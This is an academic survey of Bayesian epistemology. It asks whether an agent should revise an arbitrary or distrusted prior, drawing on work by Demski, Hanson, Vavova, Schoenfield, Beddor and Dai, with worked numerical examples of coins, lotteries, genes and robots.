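A prior can also mislead an agent even if it gives positive probability to every range of hypotheses around the true one, however narrow. Belot describes a result by David Freedman showing that, when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, such a prior can lead the agent to become more and more confident of a false hypothesis. This can't happen if the process has finitely many outcomes, as rolling a die does, or if the prior gives the true hypothesis itself a positive probability.

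### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

A weaker assumption is that one of the agent's hypotheses predicts best, even if none is true. For Solomonoff's prior, this means that some computer program is the best predictor of the world, whether or not the world is computable. Demski has a simple example in which even this assumption fails, though it seems much safer, since an AI running on a computer can only use computable predictions anyway.

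An agent watching a coin considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time or that it lands heads 1/3 of the time, and starts with even odds. Each head is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so it doubles the odds on that hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been.

| Heads minus tails | Odds on the 2/3 hypothesis | Its probability | Probability of heads on the next toss |
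|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.666 |
| +3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 0.630 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 1 to 8 | 0.111 | 0.370 |
| −10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.334 |

The coin is in fact fair, so the difference between the number of heads and tails wanders at random. With probability 1, it will return to zero infinitely often and go beyond any limit in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, the difference will typically be about 80, which makes the odds about 10²⁴ to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. The agent will be almost certain of one false hypothesis, later almost certain of the other, and so on forever. Neither hypothesis is better, because both predict a fair coin equally badly.

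The agent would do better to stop conditioning and keep its odds at 1 to 1, which would give heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss. It would do better still to add "the coin is fair" to its hypotheses. Demski argues that an agent that reasons like a Bayesian can recognise that its beliefs might never settle, and so can prefer such a non-Bayesian change.

The agent can prove that a fair coin would keep it wavering between hypotheses, but it has no clear reason to worry about this, because its prior gives a fair coin a probability of zero. According to that prior, conditioning will almost certainly lead it to the right hypothesis, after which its average penalty will be 2/9 per toss, compared with 1/4 if it kept its odds even. If the coin is fair, the penalty for even odds is still 1/4, while the long-run average penalty for conditioning is about 5/18. Conditioning is therefore better by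 1/36 in the first case and worse by 1/36 in the second, so the agent should prefer even odds only if it thinks the coin is more likely than not to be fair.

Even strong evidence won't help the agent find fault with its prior. Suppose 900 tosses produce exactly 450 heads. The probability of this is about 3 in 10²⁵ under either of the agent's hypotheses, but about 1 in 38 for a fair coin. Something is clearly wrong with the hypotheses. But the result is equally improbable under both, so conditioning leaves the agent at the even odds it started with.

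If the agent had given a fair coin even a one-in-a-million chance at the start, it would now be practically certain that the coin is fair. To add that hypothesis later, it must raise the hypothesis's probability from zero, which conditioning can't do. Its motive has to come from a doubt that its prior doesn't include, such as a general suspicion that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. People usually have such doubts, because they use the two hypotheses as a convenient model that leaves out some of what they believe. Dawid thought forecasters should treat all their probabilities this way. An agent whose prior really contained only those two hypotheses would have no reason to follow Demski's advice.

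### Correcting the numbers

The last assumption on Demski's list is that you are calibrated, or can easily become so. This is much weaker than having a true hypothesis. If a sequence goes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, someone who always gives 1 a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated despite missing the pattern. Always giving it 1/3 would be miscalibrated, because 1 comes up half the time.

Calibration still has practical value. If you bet on this sequence at a probability of 1/2, you will balance risks and rewards correctly, and nobody could improve your results just by making you bolder or more cautious, as they could if you bet at 1/3.

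Demski finds two mistakes in the argument that you must be calibrated because you would otherwise have corrected your probabilities. First, you can believe that you are miscalibrated without knowing in which direction, like the agent that never sees its coin land. Second, if you do know the direction, you should make the correction, which may be a legitimate non-Bayesian change.

The agent with two hypotheses could make such a correction. It often gives heads a probability close to 2/3 and then sees heads only half the time. It can notice this just by comparing its forecasts with the results, without thinking of a fair coin. Demski's best argument for the assumption is that adjusting your numbers in this way is usually easier than inventing a new hypothesis. He adds that calibration is computationally hard in general, so people may not be even approximately calibrated.

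Dawid's theorem implies that a coherent agent that gets feedback is certain its forecasts won't need correcting in the long run. If it recalibrates them anyway, it gives its track record more weight than its prior warrants. That may well be wise, but the agent can't justify the change using the prior it is correcting.

### Imagining the evidence

Imagining what it could see, and how it would respond, before any data arrive won't lead a coherent agent to change its prior. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. If the agent will condition on what it sees, its prior already equals the weighted average of its possible posteriors, as the reflection principle requires.

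In one of their examples, an analyst thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After five heads in a row, the probability of the unknown bias has risen to 16/19, or about 0.84. The analyst thinks another head is about 80% likely. A head would raise the probability of the unknown bias to about 0.90, and a tail would lower it to about 0.60. The expected probability after the next toss exactly equals the current one (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84), so the analyst has no reason to raise it now in anticipation of another head. The same is true however many future tosses the analyst considers.

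Metodiev and colleagues also present the principle as an argument for conditioning. This argument is less convincing, because their proof assumes that the agent already uses Bayes' rule when it learns that some event has occurred. If the data come in separate outcomes, each outcome is itself such an event, so the proof assumes most of what it is meant to establish, though they deny that it is circular.

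According to Metodiev and colleagues, when imagining data does change someone's mind, the original specification of the prior must have been faulty or incomplete. Suppose a person writes down the two hypotheses about the coin, then imagines 450 heads in 900 tosses and realises they would conclude the coin was fair. They have discovered that the prior they wrote down was not what they believed. An agent that really had that prior could imagine the same tosses and would expect to return to even odds, so it would have nothing to correct.

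Some priors are too limited for an agent to find their faults by using them. After 100 heads in a row, an agent that spreads its probability evenly over all sequences of tosses still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, and it expects a penalty of 0.25. If someone suggests Laplace's 101/102, the agent calculates an expected penalty of about 0.49 and rejects the suggestion.

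## What learning the cause of a belief does to it

In William Talbott's example, you find out that experimenters gave you your belief that fleas sing. Most people would say that you should then give up the belief. A short calculation supports this answer, but it is much less help to an agent that doubts its own prior.

Treat the belief as if it were a reading from an instrument. Let H be the claim that fleas sing, and let B be the fact that you believe it. By Bayes' rule,

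$$\frac{P(H \mid B)}{P(\text{not } H \mid B)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the probability that you would end up with the belief if fleas sing, divided by the probability that you would if they don't. The experimenters would have given you the belief either way, so the fraction is 1, and having the belief is no evidence for H. If your general knowledge of insects supports a probability of 1 in 1,000, you should go back to that. If the experimenters had first looked up the answer and usually implanted the truth, the fraction would be above 1, and you would have some reason to keep the belief even though you never reasoned your way to it.

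When you learn that a belief came from an unreliable source, the confidence you return to need not be 0.5. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the example of someone who is 0.8 confident that a wall in the next room is red. She goes in, and it looks red. If her colour vision is right 90% of the time, her confidence should rise to about 0.97. She then learns that her vision is no better than chance at telling whether the wall is red, so she should return to 0.8, or to 0.4 if she had started there.

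A suspect source also cannot be used to establish its own reliability. In *The Illusion of Defeat*, Talbott (2002) imagines a drug that makes people hallucinate a phone call from their doctor, who says that the drug doesn't affect them. Immune patients would get the same call from their real doctor, so patients can't tell from the call whether they are immune. Talbott notes that doctors would presumably find another way to inform immune patients.

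The calculation needs a value for P(H) that doesn't come from the process under suspicion. In the flea example, you can get one from your other knowledge. Dai's optimistic robot has no other knowledge, so its only value for P(H) is the 0.6 it already assigns to heads. If it puts 0.6 into the formula, it gets 0.6 back. The reasoning that leads you to stop believing in singing fleas therefore leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

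### Oxford and Harvard

Philosophers have mostly discussed cases between the fleas and the robot. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work in philosophy, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates claims that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from claims that depend on how the world is. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

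Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence irrelevant if it affected your belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences affect almost everything people believe. If they always made a belief irrational, hardly anyone would have rational beliefs about religion, morality or politics. But if they never did, you could rationally go on believing in singing fleas even after learning that an irrelevant influence had caused the belief. It is hard to say which of these influences make a belief irrational, and why.

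The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that learning the cause of a belief never undermines it. He argued that your reasons for a belief are either good or not, and if they are good, you can count it as luck that your upbringing led you to see this. Vavova objects that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine could say the same thing. Dworkin accepts such consequences, but few others will. Evidence that you have handled your evidence badly also bears on what you should believe.

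Roger White holds that learning what caused a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it. The cause matters only when it points to some other problem, usually that other intelligent people disagree with you. White considers a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students there would reject the distinction. White grants that this should still trouble Cohen. Able professors make persuasive cases even for false views, so thoughtful students sent to Harvard would probably end up agreeing with their teachers, and Oxford's students may be mistaken for the same reason. White thinks this is still a worry about disagreement.

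Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. A dictator might have brainwashed everyone, or evolution might have given the whole species a bias that helped it survive. If evolution had gone differently, it might have stopped at slugs, leaving no one to disagree with us. Vavova concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influences are two kinds of evidence of error. This account seems better than White's because it also covers a prior that everyone shares.

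Cohen could also defend keeping his belief by appealing to permissivism, the view that some evidence allows more than one rational response. For example, one person might care most about how much a theory explains and another about how simple it is, and both could be rational in accepting different theories. If accepting and rejecting the distinction are both rational, learning that he would have rejected it at Harvard doesn't show that Cohen is irrational to accept it. Miriam Schoenfield defended this argument in earlier work.

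Schoenfield makes an exception for Cohen himself, because Cohen's discovery may be evidence that his reasoning violated his own standards. Someone who values consistency might similarly learn that wishful thinking has led them to accept inconsistent beliefs. Vavova adds that the cause of a belief can be evidence that it is false, even if the belief is rational. Schoenfield's exception doesn't apply to Dai's robot. The robot's prior is its only standard, so having that prior can't violate its standards.

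### Reason to expect error

Vavova's own proposal starts from a thought experiment. You watch a video and then read data about whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data overwhelming and get your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal messages pushing a particular reading of the data, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the messages suggested. The experimenters can't tell you which half you were in.

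If you learn that there is a 50% chance that experimenters primed you, you can't dismiss this by saying, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it does, so how lucky that they didn't prime me!" One of the experimenters could reasonably say that she was lucky to have escaped priming, because she knows only that someone might have primed her, in the way that anyone might be a brain in a vat. According to Vavova, an irrelevant influence should worry you when it gives you good reason to think that you are mistaken, and a bare possibility of error isn't enough.

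You must also find this reason without relying on the belief in question or on your arguments for it. David Christensen and Adam Elga had defended similar independence principles in their work on disagreement. Vavova distinguishes two versions:

- You must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it.
- You must revise a belief to the extent that you *lack* good independent reason to think you are not mistaken about such matters.

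Vavova accepts only the first, weaker principle. The second leads to scepticism, as White had warned, because it requires an independent reason to think that you aren't a brain in a vat, and philosophers design such scenarios so that you have none. White concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks this concedes too much, since the weaker principle avoids general scepticism and still rules out the pet-therapy believer's reliance on luck.

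Under the weaker principle, Cohen's position depends on what else he knows. Suppose each university hired one of two chefs, and one of them secretly drugs the food, giving people false beliefs that no facts can change. If Cohen knows this but doesn't know which university got which chef, he has the same reason to worry as you have about the puppy. Now suppose he has good evidence that students tend to copy charismatic teachers, and that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was far more charismatic than anyone at Oxford. He may then keep his belief, because he has a reason to trust Oxford over Harvard that doesn't depend on the distinction being sound.

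In the actual case, Cohen thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one group is wrong about it, and he has no independent reason to think it is the other group rather than his own. Vavova concludes that he must become less confident, though the principle doesn't determine by how much.

She also considers a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the distinction. To assess it independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, which would leave him nothing to assess it with. The second principle would still require him to revise, but the first doesn't, because he can have no independent reason to expect error.

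This protects us from scepticism, but it protects any fundamental belief, whatever produced it, including the optimistic robot's 0.6. The robot's prior covers only coin A, so if it sets aside its opinion of coin A, it has no opinions left about how that coin will land. Vavova's principle is therefore of little use to the robot, though it works well for Cohen.

### The pilot's fuel

Even an agent with plenty of other beliefs can have trouble responding to news about its own reasoning. Schoenfield describes a cargo pilot who is asked in mid-flight to go on to Los Angeles. At first she thinks the probability that she has enough fuel is 0.5, though she knows that her instrument readings strongly support one answer or the other. She works out that they support having enough fuel, and she becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that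 pilots in this condition interpret such readings no better than chance. In fact her oxygen was normal and her reasoning was correct.

The case is a variant of one from Elga's unpublished paper *Lucky to be Rational*. Elga and Christensen both think the pilot should return to about 0.5. She was lucky to reason well, but she has no right to count on that luck once she has good reason to think she didn't have it. Christensen holds that this applies even to an ideally rational agent, because it can receive misleading evidence that it has been irrational.

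This advice conflicts with conditioning. Before takeoff, an ideal Bayesian pilot already has a probability for having enough fuel given each possible set of readings. What the dials show about the fuel doesn't depend on how much oxygen will reach her brain. Given these readings, her prior therefore assigns a high probability to having enough fuel whether or not she will be short of oxygen, so she stays confident after conditioning on the message from ground control. Ignoring the message is also the plan with the highest expected accuracy according to her prior.

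Schoenfield tries to remove the conflict by treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument too. The pilot would start with a probability of 0.5 that the readings support having enough fuel. She would raise that probability when she reached her conclusion and return to 0.5 when she heard from ground control, just as the woman with poor colour vision returns to 0.8.

But this proposal undermines itself. If the pilot should start at 0.5 on which answer the readings support, then the readings alone should leave her at 0.5 about the fuel. The readings then support neither answer, and a pilot who understood this could not conclude that they supported one.

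Schoenfield avoids the problem by distinguishing the probabilities a person would state immediately from those she would reach after careful reflection. Before she has done the reasoning, the pilot can be unsure what she would conclude on reflection. She normally treats her reflective opinion as an expert's, but stops when she hears about the oxygen. She can then doubt her own reasoning process without being unsure what rationality requires.

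This plausibly describes what people do, though Schoenfield presents it only as a sketch and doesn't claim that it describes an ideal reasoner. It is also limited, because Schoenfield suggests that the stable dispositions a person's reflection normally expresses are not themselves open to this kind of doubt. If a gene or a programmer set those dispositions, the agent has no more basic opinion to return to.

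### Where justification stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this limit is unavoidable because justification has to stop somewhere. In the discussion under *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski connects this argument with Yudkowsky's view that no argument could persuade every possible mind. Yudkowsky therefore denies that you must automatically take an outsider's view of the beliefs that others find craziest. If you have a strong reason to think you know better, their disbelief is little evidence against your belief. Hanson, by contrast, considers a belief's arbitrary origin a reason to revise it.

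The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's argument implies that you must judge your beliefs using beliefs you already have, but some may still fail. You reject the singing fleas because of what you believe about experimenters and brains, and you can likewise reject part of your own optimism because of what you believe about heredity. Hanson's argument about siblings requires only that people accept Mendel's rules and apply them to themselves, not that they trace their beliefs back without end.

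The real conflict is over the coin robot, which has already used every belief it has and found nothing wrong with its prior. Hanson would still call the prior faulty, based on a condition that the robot has no reason of its own to accept. Yudkowsky explains why it may be unable to find one. Hanson's case is therefore much stronger against people, who know a good deal about where their attitudes come from, than against an agent that has only its prior.

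### Judging a prior by its accuracy

Someone outside the robot can judge its prior without asking whether the robot would agree. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how well the belief, or the process behind it, tends to track the truth in relevantly similar situations. The believer doesn't have to be able to show this. Beddor extends the idea to priors in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*.

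Beddor scores a prior by its average accuracy over the relevantly similar situations, where accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Suppose there are two such situations, and it rains in one of them.

| Prior probability of rain | Accuracy if it rains | Accuracy if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The best prior probability for a claim is always the proportion of relevantly similar situations in which the claim is true. Beddor proves that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best prior overall spreads its probability evenly over these situations. This restores a form of the principle of indifference and specifies what to spread the probability over, but someone must still decide which situations are relevantly similar. Beddor mentions possibilities close to the actual one and possibilities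 in which conditions are normal for forming beliefs, but doesn't choose between them. The best prior can depend heavily on this choice, just as Solomonoff's prior can depend heavily on the choice of machine.

Beddor, a reliabilist, judges a first prior only by how accurate it tends to be, because it isn't the result of learning from anything. A prior that a programmer chose by tossing a coin can therefore be fully justified. Beddor judges later beliefs by the process that produced them. If one detective concludes that the butler is guilty by weighing the evidence and another by tossing a coin, only the first is justified.

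This gives Dai a reason to prefer Riana's AI to Sally's, which he wanted. In situations like theirs, one lottery ticket in 1,000 wins, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 is more accurate on average than one of 1 in 10. If coin A lands heads in half of the relevant situations, the two coin robots' priors of 0.6 and 0.4 both have an average accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for a prior of 0.5.

Beddor suggests that a prior is reliable enough if it does as well as the agent can do. By that standard, a robot that couldn't have started with a better prior than 0.6 may be justified in using it, even though 0.5 would be more accurate.

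None of this helps an agent that has only a bad prior to reason with. Beddor describes Ira, who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green the more green ones he sees. Ira would make better predictions if he conditioned a more accurate prior on the same evidence. But according to his own prior, his present method is the most reliable one, so he won't switch.

Learning a belief's cause can still matter on this account, through conditioning. In another of Beddor's examples, Art thinks a sculpture is blue. The curator tells him that it is white and under blue lights, but he goes on thinking it is blue. He presumably gave "the sculpture is blue" a low probability *given* such a statement from a curator, so his mistake is not conditioning on it. The coin robot makes no such mistake, because its prior treats the toss of coin B as irrelevant.

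### Inherited optimism

Suppose you think a friend's new restaurant has a 0.6 chance of lasting five years, and your sister, who has the same evidence, thinks it has a 0.4 chance. You then learn that the difference comes entirely from a gene for optimism that you inherited and she didn't.

You were equally likely to inherit the gene whether or not the restaurant will last, so on the simple analysis your hopeful feeling is no evidence about whether it will. You should rely on what else you know. If 30% of similar restaurants last five years and you know nothing special about this one, you should change your probability to 0.3, which is lower than even your sister's estimate.

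Hanson would also have you move your estimate towards the average for the species. Elga's and Christensen's treatment of the pilot suggests you should become less confident even if 0.6 is the perfectly rational response to your evidence. Vavova's principle gives much the same result, because you can see, without relying on any opinion about the restaurant, that inheritance favoured neither of you and that you can't both have the most accurate estimate. But her principle doesn't determine which number you should adopt.

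Dworkin would let you keep your 0.6 if your reasons are good. On Schoenfield's permissivism, you may also keep it if both estimates are rational and the gene hasn't made you violate your own standards, for instance by ignoring bad news that you would take seriously about a stranger's restaurant. White thinks the gene adds nothing to the fact that your sister disagrees with you, and that you may sometimes trust your own reasoning anyway. On Yudkowsky's argument, you don't automatically have to revise your estimate, but you may use everything you know about genes and restaurants. On Beddor's account, your prior is better than your sister's if such restaurants last in 60% of relevantly similar situations, and hers is better if they last in 40%, so the inheritance doesn't matter in itself.

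A participant in the discussion of Demski's commentary suggested that learning you have a gene for optimism should affect you in the same way as a test showing that your estimates are consistently too high. If you have already taken such a test and corrected for the result, learning about the gene shouldn't change your estimates further. That seems right for restaurants, where people can check their record, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody can check.

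The drunk programmer's AI mostly has to answer questions of that kind. Unlike the coin robot, it has other beliefs to work with. Its beliefs about number pads come from many observations, and its optimism setting hardly affects them. It can therefore set aside its opinion of the unobserved world and still think about how the programmer chose the +70. Suppose all 201 whole-number settings from −100 to +100 were equally likely, and one of them would fit the world best. The programmer had at most an 11 in 201 chance, or about 5%, of landing within five points of that setting, whichever it is. This calculation doesn't depend on any opinion about how pleasant the world is, so it looks like the kind of independent reason to expect error that Vavova requires.

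The AI can reply that 5% was the chance before the programmer hit the keys. Now that it knows the setting is +70, the chance that this is nearly right depends on how likely it is that +70 fits the world, and under the AI's prior that is quite likely. This reply follows from conditioning, but the independence principle rules it out because it relies on the opinion that is in doubt. Even if the AI accepts the principle, it still has to choose another setting. There are more settings below +70 than above it, but this is a reason to move down only if the AI already has a view of how likely each setting is to be right.

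## How an agent could repair a prior it distrusts

The drunk programmer's AI could accept that +70 is probably wrong and still not know which setting to use instead. This illustrates Dai's complaint that the pre-rationality condition doesn't tell an agent how to meet it. Hanson may be right that researchers can collect constraints first, but the AI still needs a way to repair its prior.

An agent can meet the condition by changing the wrong belief. In 2018, LessWrong user rk gave the example of a machine that puts random priors into people's heads. You come out certain that you have eleven toes, however often you count ten. You could make your beliefs consistent by supposing that the machine tends to give this prior to people who really have eleven toes, and that an optical trick is hiding one of yours. A real repair would change the prior and keep well-supported beliefs about its origin.

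### Conditioning on the facts of one's origin

The most conservative repair uses only conditioning. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski imagines a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays, so that the environment in effect gives it a new prior. Its designers can't shield it perfectly, but they can choose its probabilities so that, unless the damage is too great, it repairs itself by conditioning on evidence that a ray has changed its beliefs.

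Suppose the designers gave the robot a probability of 0.5 for some claim, and a ray changes this to 0.9. They also gave it a probability of 0.5 for the claim *given* that a ray has hit the memory cell holding its opinion, and the ray leaves this second probability unchanged. At first the robot thinks a hit very unlikely and acts on its 0.9. Then it learns about the hit from an error log, and conditioning on this returns its probability to 0.5. Its damaged beliefs can be coherent throughout. For example, if it initially gives a hit a 1% chance, then 0.9 is the weighted average of 0.5 given a hit and about 0.904 given no hit.

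This robot doesn't need a pre-prior, because it can be unsure whether its present probabilities are the ones it started with. The example also suggests a condition for a prior to correct itself when its origin had nothing to do with the truth: whichever prior the agent ended up with, it must give the claim the same probability, conditional on the facts about that origin.

But somebody has to build the property in before anything goes wrong. The surviving 0.5 serves as a backup copy, and a second ray could corrupt it. The coin robot has no backup, since it gives heads on coin A a probability of 0.6 however coin B landed. An agent that conditions on facts about its origin can correct its prior only if the prior already contains the correction.

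People seem disposed to make some of these corrections without being taught. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson says that if you knew someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change. But if a gene had shaped your prior, you would have no earlier prior to restore.

### Averaging over the agents you might have been

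LessWrong's entry on pre-rationality describes the remedy as updating to agree with the version of yourself that could have had different beliefs. The obvious way for all such versions to agree is to take some kind of average. Cowen and Hanson recommend something similar for differences in mental context, such as your recent thoughts or your style of analysis. They argue that if you don't know which context is most reliable, you should prefer an average of the estimates you would reach in many contexts to the estimate from your current one.

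In a comment on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, zulupineapple doubted that averaging arbitrary priors could achieve anything. In zulupineapple's example, everyone rolls a six-sided die at birth for each of many claims and divides the result by ten to get a prior probability. The priors range from 0.1 to 0.6 and average 0.35, and zulupineapple asked why moving to 0.35 would make anyone more accurate.

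Demski answered that it removes the random variation between people without changing their average error in either direction. The squared-error penalties confirm this.

| | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their roll (average over the six rolls) | 0.4517 | 0.1517 |
| Everyone moves to 0.35 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |

The saving is about 0.029 either way. It equals the variance of the six priors, so you can calculate it without any opinion about the claim.

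An agent that actually rolled a 6 thinks the claim is 60% likely, so it expects the move to 0.35 to raise its penalty by 0.25² = 0.0625. The move raises the penalty by 0.2625 if the claim is true and lowers it by 0.2375 if the claim is false. An adviser who knew about the 6 would recommend moving only if they thought the claim was less than 47.5% likely.

Both calculations are correct. The first averages over all the ways the die could have landed, and the second takes the roll as given. By their own probabilities, the six agents expect to lose an average of 0.029, which is exactly what an observer who ignores their rolls expects them to gain. The arithmetic can't show which standpoint we should judge the prior from. Hanson's pre-agent judges it before the roll, while a subjective Bayesian sees no reason for the agent to leave its own standpoint.

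Even judged from outside, the lower penalty doesn't make 0.35 a good prior. The average is 0.35 only because the roll is divided by ten, and dividing by seven would make it 0.5. If half the claims are true, an agent at 0.35 has an average penalty of 0.2725, which is better than the 0.3017 from rolling but worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Similarly, the average setting for the drunk programmer's AI depends on the dial's range. If all 201 settings were equally likely, the average is 0, but on a dial from −50 to +100 it would have been +25.

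Another commenter, Dacyn, thought that if you have no reason to expect your belief about a topic to be accurate, you don't really have a belief about it. Demski replied that agents still have to act, and that doing nothing is often worse than acting on a made-up probability. An agent that rejects its probability of 0.6 therefore usually needs a replacement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the argument from squared error because other measures of error can reverse the result. Suppose one person is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false. If the penalty is the square root of the distance from the truth, their average penalty is 0.5, but if both move to a probability of 0.5, each gets a penalty of 0.71. Demski accepts that such measures exist, but he thinks that in practice the penalty usually grows faster the further you are from the truth, as squared error does,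 and averaging then helps.

### A bargain between possible robots

Dai suggested how the coin robots might reach 0.5 by their own reasoning. He used updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned its evidence. Swapping heads and tails turns either of the robots that coin B could have produced into the other, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. This works only for 0.5, the one number that the swap leaves unchanged. If the optimist moved to 0.55, the pessimist would have moved to 0.45 by the same reasoning.

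Both robots can approve of the bargain without admitting that their own number was wrong. By the optimist's probabilities, its move to 0.5 raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.25, but the pessimist's move lowers the pessimist's from 0.28 to 0.25. If the optimist weights the two penalties equally, their average falls from 0.26 to 0.25. The pessimist gets the same average by its own probabilities, with the roles reversed.

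But the optimist knows that coin B landed heads and that the pessimist will never exist. By keeping the bargain, it would accept a real loss for a benefit in a situation that didn't happen. It has a reason to do this only if it cares about what would have happened, or follows the plan it would have chosen before the toss. Dai was also unsure whether the bargain should change anyone's beliefs. In updateless decision theory, agents coordinate through their actions while their preferences stay the same. The robot could turn down the 55-cent ticket on heads, as an agent that gave heads 50% would, and still believe that heads is 60% likely.

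The die example shows how much the proposal depends on symmetry. An agent that rolled a 6 expects the average penalty of the six possible agents to fall by 0.029 if they all move to 0.35. But swapping "true" and "false" changes this group, so symmetry doesn't single out a number, and the agents would first have to agree on a rule for choosing one.

Dai considered the same kind of bargain for the lottery robots. Riana's AI would become a little more superstitious about Sally's tickets, on the understanding that Sally's AI would have become a little less so. By each AI's own probabilities, this could reduce their average error. It would still be a strange way for Riana's AI to become more rational, since it would give up a sound belief to improve an AI that nobody built.

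### Which average, and of whom?

Suppose one upbringing would have given you a probability of 0.9 for some claim, and another would have given you 0.5. The simple average is 0.7. You could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so their geometric mean is 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

Dacyn pointed out in the discussion of *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* that if you average the log-odds of two versions of you, it doesn't matter whether you average before or after updating. For example, if both versions agree that some evidence is nine times as likely if the claim is false, updating on it subtracts log 9 from each version's log-odds, and therefore from their average.

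| | Simple average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then update | 0.70, then 0.21 | 0.75, then 0.25 |
| Update first (to 0.5 and 0.1), then average | 0.30 | 0.25 |

This is an advantage for someone who learns about their genes at forty, after conditioning on decades of evidence. With the simple average, their final opinion would depend on when they found out.

The log-odds average has drawbacks too. If one version of you would have been certain that the claim is false, the average is zero whatever the others think. In the die example, the rule also no longer guarantees a smaller squared-error penalty than people get on average by keeping their rolls. The log-odds average of the six priors is about 0.32, which gives a penalty of 0.458 if the claim is true, compared with an average of 0.452 for people who keep their rolls.

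Neither rule works well for combining different evidence. Suppose two people start at 0.5, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 0.7. Any average leaves them at 0.7, but someone with both pieces of evidence should have odds of 49 to 9, or about 0.84. Demski notes, following Dai, that a Bayesian who learns the average opinion might move towards it, away from it or not at all. He concludes that averaging is better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update.

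The agent must also decide whose priors to include. Hanson suggests that depending on the average attitudes of your species may be acceptable, but zulupineapple called the species an arbitrary choice. You could surely do better by leaving out toddlers and people with dementia, and better still by including only the well educated. An educated adult might therefore already expect to do better than the species average. Dacyn thought toddlers should get less weight, and should agree to this because they know how little they know. Zulupineapple answered that people who reason badly often don't realise it, and that Hanson's model doesn't allow for such weights.

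A less arbitrary choice, based on the prior's origin, is to include the priors that the same random process could have given you, each weighted by its probability. The coin robot would include two priors with equal weight, and siblings would include the outlooks that their parents' genes could have produced. This excludes toddlers, since they mainly lack evidence, but it also excludes most of the people you argue with, because their outlooks came from other families and cultures.

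Communities whose members share unusual views face a similar problem. In *Ingroup deference*, a discussion about the effective altruism movement, one participant suggested that if the movement's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start, its members should move towards the beliefs of people outside it. Another asked about cases where the movement has a good record on that question. This challenge seems fair, because selection can explain why a belief is common in a group without showing that it is false.

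### Respecting a prior without adopting it

rk looked for a way to regard other people's priors as equally good without sharing them. If you know that your friend's prior for a claim is 0.4 and yours is 0.6, you can't expect them to do equally well, because you expect 0.6 to score better. But if you don't know your friend's prior, rk argued, you can expect it to do as well as yours on average. For example, suppose you think it is either 0.8 or 0.2, with a 2/3 chance of being on the right side. The penalty you expect for your friend is 2/3 × 0.04 + 1/3 × 0.64 = 0.24, exactly what you expect for yourself.

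This is coherent, but it conflicts with Hanson's condition, which rk meant to keep. By Hanson's first theorem, once you know your own prior, other people's priors give you no further information about the world. Your friend is then no more likely to have a prior of 0.8 if the claim is true than if it is false, and you must expect a penalty of 0.28 if your friend's prior is 0.8 and 0.40 if it is 0.2. Without Hanson's condition, you can treat your friend's prior as evidence. On learning that it is 0.8, you would raise your own probability to 0.75, and you wouldn't need a rule for averaging.

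### Deferring to other people

Someone who distrusts their own outlook could give more weight to the people who actually disagree with them, but each side may prefer to wait for evidence to persuade the other. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) found experimentally that when priors differ, people expect new information to move other people's beliefs towards their own prior. A Bayesian expects this too. Before the bridge test, the optimist at 0.60 expects the result to move the pessimist from 0.40 to about 0.43 on average, while the pessimist expects to stay at 0.40 on average. However, the participants' expectations varied less with the quality of the information than a Bayesian's would.

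Cowen and Hanson argue that people should usually not wait. In their example, John and Mary see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary regards John as an honest truth-seeker who would agree with her given the same information, she has no good reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. If Mary has better eyesight than John, both should give her impression more weight.

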